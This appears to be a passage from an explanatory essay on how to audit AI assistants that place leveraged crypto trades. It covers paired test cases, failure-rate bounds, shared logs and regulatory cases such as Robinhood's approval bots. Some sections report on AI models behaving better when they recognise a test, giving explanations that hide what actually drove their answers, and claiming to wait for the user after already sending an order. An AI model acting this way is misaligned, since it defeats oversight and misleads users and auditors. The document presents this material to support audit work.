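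When a user types an order, the broker could place it without further checks if the leverage is 5x or less. Above that, the broker could show the liquidation price on its own screen and require the user to confirm. If the assistant overlooked the rent and chose 5x for a renter who asked only for "some leverage", a 5% fall would cost $1,250 instead of the $5,000 lost at 20x. The renter who asked for 20x would see the liquidation price even if the assistant had failed to mention it. Confirming the order would delay the hedger by a few seconds.

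## Auditing an assistant's decisions

A firm can adopt a sensible policy on leveraged orders without its assistant following it. To check from outside, an auditor would have to establish four things:

1. The assistant asks when a missing or worrying fact could change what it should do.
2. It acts on the answer.
3. It treats users alike when nothing relevant distinguishes them.
4. It doesn't question, delay or refuse anyone without cause.

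An assistant can easily meet one of these requirements by failing another. For example, refusing every 20x order keeps it from risking a user's rent money without asking, but also from opening a hedge at that leverage.

### Robinhood's approval software

Regulators have already dealt with software that decided which retail customers could make risky trades. In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood's brokerage firm $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. Part of the case concerned the approval US customers need before trading options.

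Robinhood customers applied for options trading in the app. According to the Tennessee Securities Division's *Consent Order*, which settled a related state case, the software assessed their account equity, employment, liquid net worth, income, risk tolerance, experience and objectives. It then approved or rejected them almost instantly, and no employee helped verify their answers. In the six months to March 2020, Robinhood approved 10,772 customers for options in Tennessee alone.

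FINRA found that these "option account approval bots" often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical information. According to the settlement document, for example, some customers under 21 claimed more than three years' experience trading options, although nobody under 18 could have had an account. Rejected customers could also reapply with different answers and be approved. In all, Robinhood approved thousands of people who failed its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags.

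An auditor who read only the approved applications could have caught the 20-year-olds but not the people who had changed their answers, because their final forms looked fine. To catch them, the auditor would also need to see the rejected attempts. Similarly, an auditor would need both chats to catch a renter who admits in one that the money is for rent, then opens a new one and leaves that out.

The penalty also covered system outages and misleading information that reached millions of customers, so it doesn't show how seriously FINRA took the approvals alone. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges. According to Robinhood (2021), the company started reviewing options accounts monthly in April 2020, more than two years after it first offered options, and downgraded accounts that no longer qualified. It made the reviews weekly in May 2021.

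### What audits of human advisers found

Researchers have also audited human advisers, the obvious standard of comparison. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each actor presented an assigned portfolio. Some had chased recent returns, which tends to suit an adviser's financial interests, while others held low-fee index funds or a lot of their employer's stock, which tends not to. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisers. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

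British regulators have used the same method. In 2013 the Financial Services Authority, which the FCA replaced, published the results of 231 mystery-shopping visits to six banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits, and in another 15% they didn't collect enough information to know whether their advice was suitable.

Actors can show how advisers treat a particular story, but measuring how much advisers tailor portfolios overall requires records of real clients. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) analysed more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. (The 2017 journal version covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).) Advisers responded to what clients told them. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios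 in risky assets, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%.

Clients' characteristics, including age, income and risk tolerance, together explained only 13% of the variation in how much risk they took. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share of a client's portfolio held in risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

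Foerster and colleagues found that advisers strongly influenced their clients' portfolios, even after accounting for the possibility that cautious clients choose cautious advisers. They followed clients who switched advisers, which let them separate each client's lasting habits from each adviser's. Where advisers kept their own investments at the firm, the best predictor of a client's portfolio was what the adviser held.

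Language models seem to follow the client's answers much more closely than human advisers do. In Ross and Lo's study, client characteristics explained 88% of the variation in the share of equities GPT-4o recommended. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for real portfolios, because Ross and Lo invented clients who differed widely, while real portfolios reflect years of history. But a study by Rumpf and colleagues, which Bakshi and colleagues cite, also found that a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

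Human advisers are therefore a low standard for tailoring. An assistant could easily beat them at matching portfolios to questionnaires and still place the renter's order without comment. The audits of human advisers also covered people who wanted advice, so they don't show how a broker would treat a customer who already has an order in mind.

### Why a convincing reply proves little

The simplest way to check an assistant is to read some of its replies. But even a thoughtful reply that mentions the user's circumstances doesn't show that those circumstances affected the decision.

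In Ross and Lo's study, for example, two other models compared the explanations that each adviser model wrote with and without web search, for a sample of 100 clients. For GPT-5.4 Nano, they rated the explanation written with web search as better tailored to the client in 87% of comparisons. Yet with web search, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that personalisation had improved.

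A model's explanation of its reasoning can mislead in the same way. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In the renter's case, an assistant might write "I know this is your rent money, so please be careful" and send the order in the same turn. An auditor can learn whether the rent affected the decision only by changing that fact, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the assistant acts differently.

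### An audit of the example order

The auditor should decide what counts as a failure, and how many failures are too many, before running any tests. This reduces the temptation to explain away awkward results. In their test of clarifying questions, for example, Bakshi and colleagues required in advance that asking a question preserve at least 80% of a model's response to a deliberate change of mind.

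The next step is to test the assistant in a simulated account. ThinkMarkets lets customers connect an assistant to a demo account, so the auditor can test the same product that customers use. If a broker has no demo account, the auditor can build a server that offers the same tools and returns invented balances and prices. Testing the whole product is important because Coinbase found that Claude handled orders differently on the web and in its desktop app.

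The auditor then writes users in pairs that differ in one fact, as a developer would for training. On the policy described earlier, the pairs might look like this:

| Fact that differs | First version | Second version | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the money | "It's for next month's rent" | "Next month's rent is already paid" | Ask before ordering only in the first |
| Other positions | $400,000 short still open | The same short closed yesterday | Order at once only in the first |
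| Understanding | Thinks a 5% fall costs $250 | Knows a 5% fall could cost $5,000 | Correct the mistake only in the first |
| User's own rule | Down this week | Up this week | Hold the order under the rule only in the first |
| Name | Maria | Mark | Nothing |

In every pair except the second, both users should have shown that they understand the risk and can afford it, apart from the fact being tested. That fact is then the only reason for the assistant to act differently. In the second pair, the user should have said nothing about understanding the risk or being able to afford it. The auditor also needs users who reveal nothing, to test whether the assistant asks when it has no information.

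Each scripted user needs replies as well as an opening message. A fixed reply may not fit the assistant's question, so the auditor can give a language model a list of facts and have it play the user. People should check a sample of the transcripts, because the model would spoil the test if it invented facts, such as savings the renter doesn't have. Some replies should be clear, others should be vague, like "yeah it's fine", and some should change the order. If the renter replies "make it 2x", the right order has $10,000 of exposure, and an assistant that opens $100,000 has ignored the reply.

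Models can respond differently to the same message, so the auditor should run every case several times and phrase the order in several ways, from a polite sentence to "20x long btc 5k now". In Bakshi and colleagues' audit, rewording the prompt changed the size of a model's swings in advice by at most 2.5 percentage points. The choice between asking the user a question and placing the order may be more sensitive to wording, because it has only two outcomes.

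With 300 pairs, five phrasings and three runs of each, the audit comes to 9,000 conversations, which is affordable. Bakshi and colleagues sent 47,264 requests in their main audit for about $98, or 0.2 cents each. Even if a trading conversation cost 50 times as much, 9,000 of them would cost about $930. Most of the expense would be people's time writing and checking the cases.

As in training, scoring starts with the order the server received and whether the assistant waited for the user's answer. The auditor then reads the assistant's text to check whether its figures were correct and whether it matched what happened. For example, the assistant fails if it wrote "I'll wait for your answer" when it had already sent the order.

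Auditors make mistakes too. Bakshi and colleagues had to set aside 7,182 requests because an oddity in a data file had made every client's risk rating one point too high. An auditor should check that the assistant received a fact before blaming it for ignoring that fact.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the assistant handles 300 cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

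p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the failure rate were above 1%, the audit would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million similar orders, at that rate |
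|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true number of failures could be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean trials can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million orders. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

The bound covers only "similar orders", so if all 300 trials involved money the user needed, it applies only to users in that position. If those users place 2% of highly leveraged orders, as assumed earlier, they account for 20,000 of every million, and the assistant might mishandle up to 200 of them. The trials would not measure how often it needlessly questions the other 980,000. For that, the auditor needs another 300 trials with users who can afford the loss, and even if the assistant made no errors in those, it might still needlessly question up to about 9,800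 orders.

Independence is harder to achieve than it sounds. Running one conversation 300 times shows how consistent the assistant is in that conversation and very little about other users. Suppose the auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't measure that correlation and has to assume a value. It is safer to write 300 different scenarios and count each one as a single trial, with a failure in any run counting against it.

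Auditors need scripted conversations as well as real ones, because a random sample of 300 real orders would contain only about six in which the user needed the money. Even if the assistant handled all six correctly, its failure rate with such users could be as high as 39%.

### Needless refusals and unequal treatment

The auditor should count harmful trades separately from refusals, needless questions and orders that the assistant fails to place without telling the user. The auditor should also measure any delay, in seconds, between the request and the order.

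Detecting a small difference between groups takes many trials. Suppose an assistant needlessly questions 3% of users who write in English and 5% of users who write in Spanish. An audit with 300 users in each group would miss the difference about three times in four. The auditor would need roughly 1,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, though using matched pairs can reduce that number.

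The effect of language is fairly simple to test, provided native speakers check the translations. A mistranslation of "spare" could make money the user can afford to lose sound like money they need.

Income is harder, because an assistant may reasonably ask a poorer user whether they can afford the loss. A fair comparison uses a higher earner and a lower earner who have both said that their bills are covered and they can afford the loss. If the assistant still questions the lower earner more often, it is relying on income instead of what the user said. The same goes for age. Retirement may reduce how much a person can afford to lose, but being 70 doesn't show that someone misunderstands leverage.

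Comparing raw averages can also lead an auditor to the wrong cause. In Bakshi and colleagues' audit, changes in the risk answer moved advice by an average of 17.1 points for the least wealthy third of households and 11.2 points for the wealthiest third. The poorer clients were also younger, so the gap alone doesn't show that they were treated worse for being poor. Once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education, they could no longer distinguish the effect of wealth from zero.

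### Records split between two firms

When an assistant trades in real accounts, a reviewer needs to reconstruct what information it had and what it did. According to FINRA's *GenAI*, complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results difficult to trace or explain. A log of messages and tool calls avoids some of this difficulty because it records events without relying on the model's explanation.

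If the customer connects an outside assistant, no single firm has the whole record.

| Record | Who usually has it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, and any memory the assistant used | Developer or deploying firm | Whether the user had mentioned the rent |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Developer or deploying firm; some settings at the broker | Whether earlier test results apply |
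| Times of tool calls and approvals | Partly both | Whether the order came before or after the user's answer |
| Price, margin, order and execution | Broker | Whether the stated liquidation price was right |
| Orders the assistant declined to send | Developer or deploying firm | Whether it refused without cause |

ThinkMarkets tells customers to treat its own log as the authoritative record if anything in the chat looks wrong. In the renter's case, that log would contain a correct 20x order and nothing about the rent. A broker's log also wouldn't contain an order that the assistant never sent, so a broker can't measure needless refusals.

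One solution is for the firm that runs the assistant and the broker to both store a random reference number for each request. The assistant's firm could also send the broker a digital fingerprint of the conversation, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The broker couldn't read the conversation, but an auditor with the user's permission could match the two records and confirm that neither firm had altered the chat. Both firms would need to agree on how long to keep the records, since the logs would contain some of the most private things people type.

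This kind of cooperation doesn't seem to be happening yet. In the letter released by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, the House Democrats quote disclosures in which brokers say they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents customers connect. They also ask the SEC whether it has required transaction logs and whether developers must keep records of trades and recommendations.

### Tracking outcomes without judging by luck

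A reviewer who knows that the renter lost the $5,000 will tend to think the assistant handled the order badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people rate the same decision as worse when they learn it turned out badly. To prevent this, reviewers should see the log only up to the moment of the order. An assistant that staked the rent without a warning made a mistake even if bitcoin rose and the renter doubled the money.

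Auditors can still use outcomes across many warnings to check an assistant's risk estimates. If the assistant tells users that the chance of a 5% fall within a week is roughly even, such falls should follow about half of those warnings. But everyone who trades in the same week faces the same bitcoin price, so 1,000 warnings in one week amount to little more than one observation. With only 52 separate weeks in a year, auditors can estimate the frequency to within about 14 percentage points.

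Outcomes for users are more informative than price movements. A month after the order, the firm could ask a sample of users whether they missed an essential payment and whether the trade worked as they had expected. It should also ask people who withdrew or were refused whether they placed the order elsewhere. Those who reply may not be typical, since users who lost their rent money may be less likely to respond.

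To find out whether a warning helped, the firm could randomly assign users to one of two acceptable versions, such as one that gives the possible loss in dollars and one that also gives the odds of that loss. If 10% of users missed a payment under one version and 8% under the other, the firm would need around 3,200 users in each group to detect the difference reliably. The comparison would show which version worked better, but not whether either was good enough.

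Robinhood's later account reviews and ASIC's work on CFD firms suggest that continuous checks matter too. A firm could have people read a few hundred conversations each week, favoring those that mention debts, bills or recent losses. They should also read some that a keyword search would miss.

### Testing again after an update

An audit that finds no problems applies only to the version of the model tested, with the same instructions, tools and settings. A new model can behave differently, and so can the same model after a small change to the broker's tool descriptions. Robinhood said in its agreement for testers of a pre-release agent that the agent used a fixed model but that users might be able to choose others later. Each of those models would need separate testing.

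Running the old and new models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose in 1,000 cases the new model corrects 30 of the old one's failures but fails in 10 cases that the old one handled properly. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But if all 10 new failures involve users who asked the assistant to stop them after losses, the firm should fix those failures before releasing the update.

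Developers sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name, so it makes sense to run a smaller set of cases every week. Some cases should stay secret, and the auditor should keep writing new ones, because public tests can end up in the training data. A model may then handle a published case about a renter correctly without having learned how to handle other renters.

### Models that recognise a test

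An assistant may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, reduced emissions when it detected laboratory conditions. When researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road, they found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

A language model can behave differently in an audit than with real users even if nobody programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. The ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes a clean audit result harder to trust.

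The example order looks like a test because the account is new, the balance is exactly $5,000, and the user mentions the rent one message before placing the order. An auditor can make the cases more natural by adding an untidy account history and unrelated chat, or by replaying real conversations, with permission, in a simulated account. The auditor can also have a model rate how artificial each case looks. If the assistant asks about the rent in 98% of the obvious tests and 80% of the realistic ones, the lower figure is a better estimate of how often it would ask real users, though the realistic cases may also be harder.

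The most convincing check is the one used on human advisers, in which the adviser has no reason to suspect an audit. Testers could open real accounts and place small orders through them. A $50 stake at 20x gives $1,000 of exposure, and opening and closing the position costs about $1 in fees at the rate assumed earlier. Three hundred such trades would cost about $300 in fees, before any gains or losses from changes in bitcoin's price. Testers would need the regulator's or the broker's permission to give false details, and small stakes may not trigger the warnings that a $5,000 order would.

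### Who could carry out or require an audit

Developers can test a model before release and see more of its workings than anyone else. They also want it to pass, so their results would be more credible if outsiders chose some of the test cases. Brokers have demo accounts and order records, but a broker that profits from trading may care more about needless refusals than about renters the assistant missed.

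Independent researchers can do a good deal of this auditing. Bakshi and colleagues are four people with no institutional backing, and their audit and clarification test together cost about $162. They released their code and all the models' replies, so anyone can check the work. Access is a bigger obstacle than money. Robinhood's agreement for its pre-release agent barred testers from discussing the agent's limitations, or their experience of testing it, with outsiders without the company's written approval. A regulator shouldn't accept such a clause for a product that trades customers' money, though it may be normal for unfinished software.

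The Robinhood settlement offers a model for compulsory audits. The firm had to hire an outside consultant to review its weak points, including how it approved customers for options. The Tennessee Securities Division then required access to the consultant's report and a written statement that Robinhood had followed the recommendations or done something at least as effective. A regulator could require the same before a broker lets assistants place leveraged orders, rather than after thousands of bad approvals.

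FINRA is moving in that general direction. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that its oversight report for 2027 scrutinizes AI agents and urges brokers to tighten their controls on AI. FINRA has no such authority over a developer that isn't a member, but a broker decides which assistants may connect to its server. The broker could refuse to enable leveraged trading for any assistant whose developer won't supply test results and keep the conversation logs. Because most current products use the same few models, developers could reuse much of the testing, and each broker would mainly need to check its own tools and settings.
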